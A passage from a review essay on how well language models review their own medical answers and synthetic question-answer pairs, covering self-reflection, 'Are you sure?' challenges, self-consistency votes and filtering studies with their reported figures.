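GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its first answers on each of the three tests without revising them. On HeadQA, 91% of the first answers were right, so a perfect reviewer would have accepted a similar share. On PubMedQA, only 354 of the 500 first answers were right, but GPT-4o accepted at least 425. At least 71 wrong answers, about half of its errors on that test, therefore passed the first review. The true number is probably higher, because GPT-4o made the fewest revisions on PubMedQA.

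Zhan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. Once a model has settled on an interpretation, its review may justify that interpretation instead of testing it. A simpler possible explanation is that the model lacks the fact it would need to detect the mistake. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they call for different remedies. Hiding the original reasoning from the reviewer might reduce confirmation bias, while a missing fact has to come from a source outside the model.

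More rounds of review didn't improve accuracy, which settled after a few rounds. Few questions came near the ten-round limit. GPT-4o-mini flagged problems in its answers more often than GPT-4o did, mostly on MedQA, where its accuracy went up and down from round to round.

*m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the missing-fact explanation. The researchers trained models of two sizes to reason at length about medical questions. Accuracy rose as the models wrote more, up to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers also tried adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop, which makes it continue and often leads it to check its work. This brought little benefit and sometimes made right answers wrong, because a model that had learned something false would reconsider a correct answer in light of it. Model size mattered much more. After training on the same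 1,000 examples, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.2% across the tests and the 7-billion-parameter model 57.8%. Larger models generally store more knowledge, but they also reason better, so the gap isn't due to knowledge alone.

A model reviewing answers can also report errors that aren't there. *MedFact* (2025) tests whether models can find errors in Chinese medical texts, which is closer to checking a generated question and answer than taking an exam is. *MedFact* applied the "Wait" method to the larger *m1* model and to a general reasoning model. Performance did not improve, and the longer reasoning led the models to report more false errors, a tendency the paper calls over-criticism.

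### Removing diagnoses from a list

Self-review did better in psychiatry, where the models could only delete diagnoses. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 106 teaching cases from a companion book to DSM-5-TR, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Each model listed the diagnoses it thought applied. It then compared them two at a time and decided whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the case better. If it chose one, the procedure deleted the other. Cases where the model listed only one diagnosis stayed as they were.

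| Model | Right diagnoses removed | Wrong diagnoses removed | Share of listed diagnoses that were right | Share of the book's diagnoses that the model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 124 | 54 of 133 | 53% to 63% | 77% to 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 127 | 19 of 86 | 63% to 67% | 79% to 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 125 | 36 of 108 | 57% to 64% | 75% to 73% |
| o3-pro | 9 of 135 | 8 of 48 | 76% to 78% | 82% to 78% |

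The positive predictive value, the share of listed diagnoses that were right, rose for all four models, and the overall effect was statistically significant (P = 0.007). Sensitivity, which here means the share of the book's diagnoses that the models listed and not a checker's sensitivity to wrong pairs, fell by two to four points in every model. This change was not statistically significant, but that does not mean the check did no harm, because a procedure that only deletes diagnoses can never raise sensitivity. In total, the models removed 117 wrong diagnoses and 23 right ones.

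Pruning a list is easier than replacing a single answer, much as filtering a set of question-answer pairs is safer than revising it. The model only has to notice that a diagnosis doesn't belong, and a mistaken removal loses one correct diagnosis without adding a wrong one. The models also had plenty to remove, since their initial lists averaged between 1.73 and 2.42 diagnoses per case, compared with 1.54 in the book.

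The benefit shrank as the first list improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed 18 wrong diagnoses for every correct one, but o3-pro removed slightly more correct ones than wrong ones. Even so, o3-pro's list became a little more accurate, because the model removed 17% of the wrong diagnoses and only 7% of the correct ones.

It's debatable how much reflection this involved. The published prompt for the check contains the names of two disorders but no description of the patient, and each check ran without any earlier text. The model therefore couldn't reconsider the case and could only apply general knowledge about which diagnoses tend to exclude each other. For example, the manual rules out adjustment disorder when the symptoms meet the criteria for another mental disorder. The first prompt included an instruction to leave out incorrect diagnoses, but only the second mentioned that one diagnosis might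 explain another. As with the word-coverage task in the 2023 experiments, a fuller first prompt might have produced some of the gain without any review.

The closest equivalent in checking generated question-answer pairs is to delete doubtful pairs, or doubtful statements from a rationale. The psychiatric result doesn't support letting a model rewrite the answers.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Alohali, Almusaeeb and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, gave five models 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics and communication from a question bank for the American medical licensing examination. After each answer they asked, "Are you sure?" The score of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 90% to 77.5%, the largest drop in a medical test of this kind. The other four models,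 including the finished o1, never changed an answer.

After reviewing its answers to 40 questions, o1-preview had changed 12 of them, and its number of right answers had fallen from 36 to 31. Only one combination fits these totals: it made eight right answers wrong, made three wrong answers right, and replaced one wrong answer with another. It therefore changed all four of its wrong answers but only eight of its 36 right ones. Its score still fell because it had started with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. If the researchers had discarded the 12 answers it changed, the remaining 28 would all have been right. Four errors are far too few to rely on, but the example shows how a model's changes can help filter out wrong answers even when accepting those changes lowers its score.

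The other models' consistency does not show that they can check their own answers. GPT-4 kept ten wrong answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept five each, and o1 kept its only wrong answer.

Alohali and colleagues describe their question as a stress test of scepticism, which differs from a review because "Are you sure?" usually suggests doubt in conversation. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such challenges on ten models of the time, using seven non-clinical classification tasks. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Neither sentence contains any information about the task, so the additional loss must come from the stated disagreement. The models did change wrong answers more often than right ones, at 36.4% versus 24.8% after a plain "Are you sure?"

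*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five openly available models, in which a simulated user made a false claim about one of 500 medical questions. When the claim came with the question, the models gave a wrong answer matching it 2.53% of the time. When it came after a correct answer, the models changed their answer to agree with it 6.99% of the time. These later challenges succeeded 9.0% of the time for a user who claimed to be a physician and 5.1% for a layperson. Challenges that cited invented sources succeeded less often, apparently because the models examined the evidence more closely.

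Reflection didn't protect the models in these conversations. Ping and colleagues found that the reasoning models wrote before replying contained more self-reflection after a challenge than when the claim came with the question, and the models that reflected were more likely to give in. This is only an association, since a model that is about to give in may reflect more for that reason. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged every trial. It had the lowest rate of giving in after a challenge, at 0.41%, but this figure is the least trustworthy because the model judged itself, although its verdicts agreed well with human raters' on a sample of 480.

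The review prompt that Zhan and colleagues used puts less of this pressure on the model. It doesn't include a claim that the answer is wrong, and it offers "satisfied" as a normal outcome. No model lost more than two points with this prompt, while o1-preview lost 12.5 after "Are you sure?", though the questions and models differed. The experiments with challenges are therefore poor evidence on whether a model can check its own work. They are more useful as a guide to wording prompts, since hinting at a mistake will probably make a model abandon more right answers.

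### Self-reflection on written answers

Early support for self-reflection in medicine came from written answers, which leave more room for partial improvement than multiple-choice answers. In the 2023 paper *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, a model first wrote background knowledge about a question and scored that text for factuality. If the score was too low, the model received the score as feedback and rewrote the text. It then used this background to answer the question. CTRLEval, a separate program, scored how well the answer agreed with the background, and the language model sentence-BERT measured how closely the answer matched the question. After a low score, the model rewrote the answer or started over.

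Crowd workers judged a sentence factually inconsistent if references contradicted it or could not confirm it. With the method, the share of such sentences fell from 8.1% to 6.3% in ChatGPT's answers and from 8.7% to 7.4% in those of Vicuna, a small open model. These are modest reductions of roughly a fifth for ChatGPT and about 15% for Vicuna.

Ji and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. They scored answers with an automatic measure of agreement with the source text or reference answer, which runs from −1 for contradiction to 1 for full agreement. On PubMedQA, ChatGPT scored 0.585 when it answered directly and 0.682 with the full method, in which the prompt names the kind of fault to fix. It scored lower than its direct answers when the prompt asked it to refine its text without naming the fault (0.552) and when it did no refinement at all (0.518).

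The method is only partly self-reflection. It used no documents, but two of the three scores that triggered a rewrite came from models other than ChatGPT. CTRLEval was also one of the measures of success, and gains on it are weak evidence of improvement because the method kept rewriting answers until they scored high enough on CTRLEval.

*The doctors of the future*, a 2026 study of chatbots in andrology (male reproductive health), has a similar problem. It reports that average scores rose significantly after self-correction, from 3.37 to 7.37 for GPT-4o, from 3.66 to 6.11 for Gemini and from 3.30 to 4.84 for GPT-4. These averages appear to cover only the answers that had already received a poor grade (9 for GPT-4o, 18 for Gemini and 13 for GPT-4). If so, outside grading had already identified the mistakes, as an answer key would, and the result doesn't show that the chatbots could have found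 them alone.

### Training a model to reflect

Some researchers have tried to train models to reflect on medical questions instead of prompting them to do so. In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the 2023 experiments, built training examples from medical entrance examinations and online consultations. For the examinations, the model Qwen2.5-32B answered each question several times, and the researchers used the answer key to pick out its wrong answers. They then told the model it had made a mistake. The model wrote a question aimed at the gap in its knowledge, answered it from memory and used that answer to retry the original question.

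The researchers repeated the last step ten times for each reflection and kept the reflection only if it led to the gold label at least eight times. For consultations, they hid medical terms in the doctors' replies and required the model to restore them. They can often describe MedReflect as free of outside help because the trained model uses nothing outside itself when it answers a new question.

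The external check came during training, when the researchers used known answers to find the model's errors, tell it that it had made one, and decide which reflections it should learn from. Kumar and colleagues similarly relied on known answers to train a model to correct its own mathematics.

Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 of these examples raised its accuracy on MedQA from 57.0% to 75.5%. A copy trained on the same examples without the reflections, so that each went straight from the wrong answer to the right one, scored only 57.3%. This is good evidence that the reflections helped, but weaker evidence that the model learned to reflect, because the reflections also contain medical facts that the copy never saw.

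The gain on PubMedQA, from 55.6% to 75.3%, is harder to trust because the starting score looks too low. *m1* reports 71.3% for the same untrained model, which would reduce the gain to four points. Every reflection example contains a mistake followed by its correction, so the trained model may sometimes write a mistake it would not otherwise have made. The reported accuracies cover only final answers, so they can't show how many correct first answers became wrong after reflection.

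Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, also relied on an answer key. Their system explored many branching lines of reasoning for each MedQA training question, and scored each step by the final answers that followed from it:

*v* = (right answers − wrong answers) / all answers

If 9 of the 12 paths from a step end in the right answer, the step scores (9 − 3)/12, or 0.5. The researchers used these scores to build pairs of texts in which one reflection corrected an error and the other led to a further error. They trained models to prefer the successful reflection, and included some pairs of ordinary good and bad reasoning in the training. Average accuracy over seven medical tests rose for all seven models, by 1.15 to 3.59 points. These gains are far smaller than those of *MedReflect*, but they held across models with very different earlier training.

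Yang and colleagues also measured how often a model can correct a wrong answer. They collected wrong answers to MedQA questions, added the sentence "Wait! I need to carefully rethink my earlier thought" and let the model continue.

| Model | Wrong answers changed | Changed answers that became right | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 5.4% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
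| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, before training | 9.5% | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, after training | 14.2% | 21.5% | 3.1% |

The last column multiplies the other two. Training more than doubled the repair rate of both models, but even HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medical reasoning, left about 97% of its wrong answers unrepaired. After training, it scored about 74% on MedQA. At that accuracy, a reviewer that repairs 3.1% of wrong answers raises the score only if it makes fewer than about 1.1% of right answers wrong. That rate is unknown because the repair test included only wrong answers.

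Training helped more when the model had not yet reached an answer. When HuatuoGPT-o1 had to continue from a flawed reasoning step, it reached the right answer 46.2% of the time before training and 56.9% after. A copy trained only on the pairs of ordinary reasoning was right 45.0% of the time, so the improvement came from the reflection pairs. Kang and colleagues similarly found that training on reflective solutions in mathematics mainly improved the first answer.

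Some of this ability carries over to other tasks. After training on medical questions alone, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.0% to 28.0% on logic puzzles and from 27.6% to 29.3% on diagnosis from patient records. A developer could therefore train a reviewer on old examinations with answer keys, then use it to check newly generated question-answer pairs that have no key. Neither *MedReflect* nor *Med-REFL* tested this, and the reviewer would also have to detect flaws in the questions themselves.

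## Models reviewing the questions and answers they wrote

Testing whether self-reflection can replace staged verification would require applying both methods to the same generated medical question-answer pairs and having clinicians grade the results. No such experiment is known, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from medical projects that checked generated pairs against text and from experiments, mostly outside medicine, that compared self-review with no review.

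### The nearest medical experiments

*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write its own training questions about rare diseases and check them against medical text. Starting from a hospital record, the model searches a collection of 57 million passages and existing question-answer entries, then writes a question and a reference answer from what it finds. A copy of the same model runs a new search using the question and any answer options, so it reviews the pair with text that the model did not have when writing it. It rejects the pair if the question is incoherent or the new passages directly contradict the answer.

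An independent audit rated 84% of the accepted questions as valid. Some of the invalid ones got through because the checker accepts a pair when the evidence is inconclusive, which Dai and colleagues chose to keep the questions as varied as possible. The PTEN pair could easily get through, since a passage about PTPN11 doesn't rule PTEN out. The 84% doesn't show how much the check helped, since that depends on how many questions were valid beforehand.

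A set with this share of invalid pairs can still be useful for training, though it would be much harder to justify as a test set. Reinforcement learning on the accepted questions and the labelled hospital cases raised the larger model's accuracy on rare diseases from 42.1% to 51.6%.

In *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025), a verifier grades multiple-choice questions about medical images in stages, using the same images, captions and reference text as the model that wrote the questions. Of the 23,635 questions it could grade, 22,903 met the essential requirements, so this stage removed only about 3%. The verifier then awards points for qualities such as plausible wrong options and deducts them for faults such as a second right answer or a medical inaccuracy.

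A model with access to a reference may still check its work poorly. In *SAGE*, a small model that compared its own question-answer pairs with definitions from MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary, produced worse results than Li and colleagues' main method, which uses self-consistency.

*Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) tested the effect of self-review separately from that of outside evidence. GPT-5.5 re-examined its reasoning on 100 existing medical questions without the entries from SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology, that the full method supplies. This brought no significant gain, and Zhan and colleagues found much the same with older models. In *MedZERO* (2026), one model writes medical questions and another answers them using outside knowledge tools. *MedZERO* scored up to 18.7 points higher than earlier systems that train on their own questions, but it differs from them in too many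 ways for the gap to measure the value of evidence.

### Clinical questions from Dutch guidelines

*Generating and Evaluating an Automated Dutch Clinical QA Benchmark* (Straathof, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests self-review of generated medical question-answer pairs more directly. Straathof had GPT-4o-mini write questions from 30 randomly chosen passages of the Dutch guidelines for general practitioners. Each question describes a patient and asks for one clinical decision. Each answer is two or three sentences long and comes with a supporting quotation from the passage.

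The model processed every passage under seven conditions. In the simplest, it received only instructions. Other conditions added a worked example, a request to reason before writing, or both. In the remaining three, the model wrote a draft and then reviewed it. Straathof combined four automatic measures into one score:

score = 0.40*F* − 0.25*H* + 0.25(*J*/5) + 0.10*B*

*F* is faithfulness, or how strongly sentences in the passage support the answer, as scored by a small model trained to compare sentences. *H* is a penalty based on how much the answer contradicts the passage. *J* is GPT-4o-mini's rating out of 5 for qualities such as correctness and safety, and *B* measures how much of the passage's content the answer retains.

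| First prompt | Combined score, without and with review | Faithfulness | Contradiction | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.382 and 0.465 | 0.252 and 0.471 | 0.001 and 0.006 | 4.46 and 4.42 |
| With an example | 0.457 and 0.476 | 0.423 and 0.475 | 0.001 and 0.003 | 4.59 and 4.54 |
| With an example and reasoning | 0.508 and 0.409 | 0.555 and 0.409 | 0.010 and 0.066 | 4.59 and 4.32 |

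Self-critique after plain instructions scored 0.465, third among the seven conditions. The best condition used an example and reasoning but no review, and Straathof used it to write the final set of 375 pairs. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant.

Review raised the combined score for two of the three prompts, but contradictions increased and the model's own rating fell for all three. With plain instructions, the entire gain came from faithfulness, and the other three measures got slightly worse.

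Higher faithfulness may mean only that the review brought the answer closer to the guideline's wording. During the review, the model saw the passage again and was allowed to improve the wording and structure, but not to rewrite content from the source. It was not asked to look for clinical mistakes. The faithfulness measure can also miss serious errors. In one passage, the evidence that flu vaccination helps people with asthma was described as very uncertain, but an answer that recommended the vaccine based on that evidence scored 0.69.

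Rewriting can also add errors, even when the prompt forbids changes to the content. One case described a man with sudden severe breathlessness, chest pressure and known low blood pressure. The quoted guideline sentence called for an ambulance and a home visit. The reviewed answer added a recommendation to give him a nitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, whether or not he had chest pain. Straathof attributes the addition to the rewriting step.

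No clinician graded the seven conditions. In a later part of the thesis, a general practitioner graded answers to 30 asthma questions, and these grades were compared with scores from two automatic tools, RAGAS and RAGChecker. One question was about a mild attack that had not improved enough after an inhaler, and the answer gave the treatment for a severe attack. The practitioner gave the answer the lowest mark for safety. RAGChecker gave it full marks because it matched the retrieved passage, which was about the wrong kind of attack. A score based on agreement with a passage can therefore be high for a dangerous answer, so the ranking of the seven conditions is weak evidence of their medical quality.

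### Aerospace questions and explicit rules

Self-review looks more useful when the model has explicit rules to apply. In *STELLA*, Kim (2026) built a test for search systems from NASA technical reports and had models write the queries. The subject is far from medicine, and the experiment covers only questions, because the queries have no written answers.

The model first writes a simple query about a passage, then two more detailed versions. At each step it writes a line of feedback on its own work and uses it in the next version. The feedback covers rules such as making the query answerable from the passage alone and not asking for a yes or no. Kim tested eight models with and without this self-reflection, sampling 100 queries of each of two types from every model. A language model scored the queries from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

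The four large models improved on all five criteria. The biggest change was in GPT-5's score for how well the passage alone could answer its queries, which rose from 3.22 to 3.99. For the four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, the average score on this criterion fell, and the overall average fell slightly, although Qwen3-8B improved a little. Kim suggests that small models lack the reasoning ability to criticise their own work, and that a mistaken criticism can make a reasonable query worse.

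These gains are partly due to the scoring criteria, which closely match the rules that the models had checked during self-reflection. Kim also states that GPT-5 was the language model used throughout the work, so it probably graded its own queries. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a large model can revise a question to follow written rules. A medical developer could use such a review to find questions that the source passage doesn't answer, but *STELLA* did not test whether the answers are medically true.

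### Fifteen verdicts on every answer

The strongest case for self-checking comes from an experiment in which models filtered their answers instead of revising them. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions without answers in mathematics, science and programming, but not medicine. Each model wrote eight candidate answers per question, judged them itself using three checks, and then trained on those that remained.

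In the cycle-consistency check, the model reads the answer without seeing the question, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the original. This catches answers that don't address the question. In the factuality check, the model looks for false statements, miscalculations and faulty logic, and is told to lean towards accepting the answer when unsure. In the stricter correctness check, the model works out its own solution, compares the answer with that solution, and accepts the answer only if it is complete and at least 95% correct.

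The model ran each of the three checks five times, and one negative verdict among the 15 was enough to discard an answer. This rule can filter out most wrong answers even when single verdicts are unreliable. Suppose each verdict is favourable 95% of the time for a right answer and 80% of the time for a wrong one. If the verdicts were independent, a right answer would receive 15 favourable verdicts with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, and a wrong one with probability 0.80¹⁵, or 3.5%. If half the original answers were right, only about 7% of the answers kept would be wrong.

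In practice, the verdicts are not independent because they all come from one model, as with self-consistency, so an error the model makes consistently may pass all 15 checks. The rule also discards many correct answers, which is why it worked best with eight candidates per question. With only one candidate, stricter checking sometimes left too little training data.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model did better on all six tests that Lee and Liang had held back.

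| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 59.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT February 2025, mathematics | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 50.8 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, programming | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 37.5 | 41.9 |

The average gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large, such as 16.7 points for mathematics, because it adds together the gains on the two tests in each domain.

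Filtering accounts for much of the improvement but not all of it. In mathematics, training on unfiltered answers raised the average by about 2.4 points. Filtering the answers by asking one plain question about correctness five times raised it by 4.9 points, and using the three checks together raised it by 8.4. In programming, the model improved when trained on filtered answers but got worse when trained on unfiltered ones.

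The difference between 4.9 and 8.4 also suggests that dividing a check into separate questions can help even when the checker has no outside evidence, so some of the benefit of a staged medical check may come from the staging itself. However, the three-part check required 15 favourable verdicts, while the plain check required only five, so the extra verdicts could explain part of the difference.

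The 8-billion-parameter model gained less in mathematics (4.6 points) and science (2.7 points), but slightly more in programming (5.0 points). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 4.4 points in science, but its score on GPQA Diamond rose only from 16.7% to 26.4%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by 0.9 points.

Lee and Liang also used the checks without any training, to choose among eight new answers to each test problem. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT, close to its scores after training. This took up to 168 calls per problem, with eight to write the answers and up to 160 to check them. The standard set by Huang and colleagues would also require the result to beat a majority vote using the same number of calls.

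These results conflict less than they seem to with the failures of self-correction, because the models discarded doubtful answers instead of rewriting them. In mathematics, the checker can also solve the problem again, and a mistake in one attempt will probably not recur in the next.

The PTEN pair shows how a false medical fact might pass these checks. A model would easily infer the question from the statement that a mutation in PTEN causes Noonan syndrome, so the pair would pass the cycle-consistency check. The factuality check relies on what the model has already learned and leans towards acceptance. In the correctness check, the model would work out its own answer, which would match if it had learned that the gene is PTEN. Repeating the checks would catch the error only if the model were uncertain. GPQA Diamond includes biology, so the science result is somewhat encouraging for subjects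 that depend on knowledge, but it doesn't show how often the checks caught a false fact.

Lee and Liang's models also started from existing questions. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which is not about medicine either, describes a self-check for models that write both the question and the answer. The model answers its question again in a fresh context, without seeing what it intended when writing the question, and the pair is kept only if the answer is the same. This could remove some ambiguous questions. For example, a model asked again which gene causes Noonan syndrome might name SOS1 instead of PTPN11, and the pair would be discarded. The check would miss a false answer that the model gives both times.

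### Faults that no single pair shows

Both the cycle-consistency check and a clinician's review examine one question-answer pair at a time, so they can't detect faults in the set as a whole. If 300 of 1,000 generated pairs were rewordings of "Which gene most often causes Noonan syndrome?" with the correct answer, PTPN11, a clinician with the gene table would pass every one. But that single fact would account for 30% of the marks if the set were used as a test, or 30% of the examples if it were used as training data.

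Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, measured which parts of a text models draw on when they write questions about it. Two sizes of Qwen3 wrote questions, summary requests and other tasks about three document collections, including LongHealth, which contains long clinical documents about ten patients. The larger model then identified the part of the text that each question or task drew on.

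The models wrote about 65,000 requests from LongHealth, roughly one for every seven characters of text, but 14% to 25% of the text never supported a request. Coverage grew quickly at first and then levelled off as the models returned to passages they had already used. Some of the unused text may not have been worth a question, since clinical documents contain much routine wording. The repetition is harder to justify, because within a single type of prompt, much of the text was often either unused or used five or more times.

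Developers often vary the prompt to get more varied questions. Alimaskina and colleagues tried five types of prompt, which together covered more text than any one of them, but the questions still tended to come from many of the same passages. They measured the overlap between two types by dividing the amount of text that both had used by the amount that either had used. The average was between 0.39 and 0.46 for the two larger collections. Two random selections that each covered 60% of a document would overlap by 0.43, so these averages are weaker evidence of a shared tendency towards certain passages than they seem.

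A small experiment gives better evidence that appearance influences the choice. Alimaskina and colleagues picked paragraphs that were not prominent and added a line above each calling it the most important passage in the excerpt. The share of questions that drew on these paragraphs rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although the paragraphs had not changed. This test used a research paper, but headings and lists in a clinical guideline could plausibly have a similar effect.

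More varied prompts can lower quality. In another test, the larger model wrote 5,000 requests of each type about a table with 600 cells. The plain factual prompt covered 504 cells, and 99.5% of its questions had support in the table. The prompt for summaries covered 385 cells, and 47.8% of its requests lacked support. The prompt for creative questions covered no cells, and 90.4% of its requests lacked support. Much medical reference material consists of tables, such as lists of genes or drug doses, so a developer who adds prompt types for variety may get more unsupported questions without covering more facts.

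Checking each pair against the source can remove some of this unsupported material. For LongHealth, 10.2% of the smaller model's requests and 2.9% of the larger model's had no reliable support in the text. But the same review can make coverage worse if it tends to reject questions on rare or difficult subjects. Requiring 15 favourable verdicts seems especially likely to do this, because a model will probably be less consistent on subjects it has learned poorly. *On-Policy Self-Training* adds an opposing filter that discards questions the model in training already answers reliably. This removes easy repetition, but it does not detect hard questions that duplicate one another.

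Finding duplicate questions requires comparing them in pairs. For *MedDiscover*, a system that answers questions from research papers on metabolomics (the study of the small molecules in cells and tissues), GPT-4.1-mini wrote three questions per paper. The developers then put the questions into a standard form, for instance by converting them to lower case, and removed duplicates. Changing the case won't reveal that two differently worded questions ask for the same gene. To find such duplicates, a developer could compare the facts in the answers or the source passages that support them.

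A developer can also prevent much of the clustering by deciding in advance what each question should be about. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this by inserting meaningless fragments of web-page code into the documents. Across six models, an average of 52.6% of the questions for LongHealth were about these fragments. Asking for four questions on different aspects of a passage reduced this to 32.1%, and assigning each question to a particular sentence reduced it to 17.4%. However, working sentence by sentence may miss clinical questions that depend on several parts of a record, such as a drug on one page and a laboratory result on another.

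## Filtering medical training data with a small model

In *SAGE*, Li and colleagues assign each question a topic in advance from MeSH, the list of topics the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical research. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes multiple-choice questions on these topics, each with an answer and a rationale. It then answers each question again and keeps only the question-answer pairs whose answers it reproduces. A fresh model trained on 10,000 of these pairs averaged 68.12% on five medical tests.

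When Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B check its finished question-answer pairs against MeSH definitions, a form of external verification, the trained model averaged only 64.54%. This result counts against checking with outside evidence, but less strongly than the 3.6-point gap suggests.

### Writing from one concept or several

SAGE starts from 1,000 existing exam questions with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. A program finds the MeSH terms and their synonyms in each question, ignoring broad terms such as "Disease".

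When a question yields a single term, Li and colleagues give Qwen3-4B that term, its MeSH definition and an aspect to cover, such as pathology or adverse effects. They call this atomic generation. Given "Chronic Pain" and pathology, the model generated a question about which change is associated with chronic pain. The generated answer was increased production of a particular receptor in nerve cells near the spine.

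When a question yields several terms, the model writes a new question that connects them, often a patient case. For this associative generation, it receives two example questions but no definitions. The examples come from a pool of the original 1,000 questions and every pair accepted so far. Any new MeSH term in an accepted question becomes a topic in the next round, so the set gradually expands to subjects the original questions didn't cover.

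### Three more answers

SAGE checks a question-answer pair by having Qwen3-4B answer the question three more times. It accepts the pair if the original answer matches the majority answer. Like any self-consistency vote, this check can accept a wrong answer if the model makes the same error consistently.

Suppose that the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time. A pair with that answer passes if at least two of the three new answers repeat it, and the probability of this is

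0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The wrong pair therefore passes about 90% of the time. With five new answers instead of three, it would pass 94% of the time, so a larger vote makes this kind of error more likely to pass.

The vote can still improve a data set. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and is right 80% of the time on 900 of them and wrong 80% of the time on the other 100. It will write about 260 wrong question-answer pairs, including 180 on questions it usually gets right. The vote keeps only 19 of those 180, but 72 of the 80 wrong pairs on the other questions. The error rate falls from 26% to 12%, and about four in five of the remaining errors are falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

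The vote can also cancel the benefit of a definition. In atomic generation, the model writes the pair with the definition in its input, but generates the three new answers from the question alone. If the definition leads it to a correct answer that it would otherwise give only 20% of the time, the pair has about a 10% chance of passing. The vote therefore tends to discard facts the model rarely gets right without the definition, which are the most useful ones for training.

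The 80% example assumes that a model has fixed answer probabilities for each question and draws each answer independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this assumption can explain. The assumption accounted for nearly all of the agreement in five openly available models. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and less on competition mathematics.

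Models often make consistent errors on hard questions, giving the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers per question from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 28% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five small models 200 medical questions from MedQA, each worded five ways. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings of 77 questions. Questions that a model writes for itself may be easier, so the share of consistent errors in SAGE could be lower.

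Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that larger models gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 samples about as often as smaller ones, although their inconsistent errors were much rarer. A different model may help more than a larger one, because Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so.

For *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a set of questions on traditional Vietnamese medicine, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the questions and Qwen2.5-32B answered them as part of a consistency filter that removed 269 of 3,459. Human evaluators accepted 94.2% of the 500 questions they checked. Without a similar review of unfiltered questions, this rate doesn't show how much the second model contributed.

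### What the vote adds, and what it leaves unchecked

Li and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered pairs, so the vote's contribution to the 68.12% is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this acceptance rule for reasoning questions outside medicine. The rule kept 2,926 of 5,000 pairs written by Qwen3-4B. Training on the kept pairs gave an average accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 53.0% for training on all 5,000.

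Nearly all of that gain came from mathematics. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 72.3% on one set of competition problems, but only from 44.4% to 45.5% on GPQA. This would be expected if the vote mainly removes calculation errors, although the pairs may also have contained little relevant to GPQA. Medical questions depend heavily on knowledge, so the GPQA gain is probably the better guide for them.

The vote also compares only the letter of the chosen option, while the model in training learns from the rationale too. One sample question from Li and colleagues describes a woman with a two-week history of forearm pain and a firm lump on her wrist. The answer, a ganglion cyst, is reasonable, but the rationale calls her two weeks of pain chronic and says the cyst arises from "the ganglia of the tendon sheaths", structures that don't exist. Three more votes for the same letter would not reveal either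 mistake, but checking the rationale against a definition of chronic pain would probably reveal the first.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) suggests that this weakness is general. Six models answered clinical questions, and their explanations tended to be less faithful when their answers were more consistent (a rank correlation of −0.47). Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the clinical concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. An unfaithful explanation isn't necessarily medically wrong, but agreement on an answer is a poor reason to trust the explanation given for it.

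### Checking finished pairs against definitions

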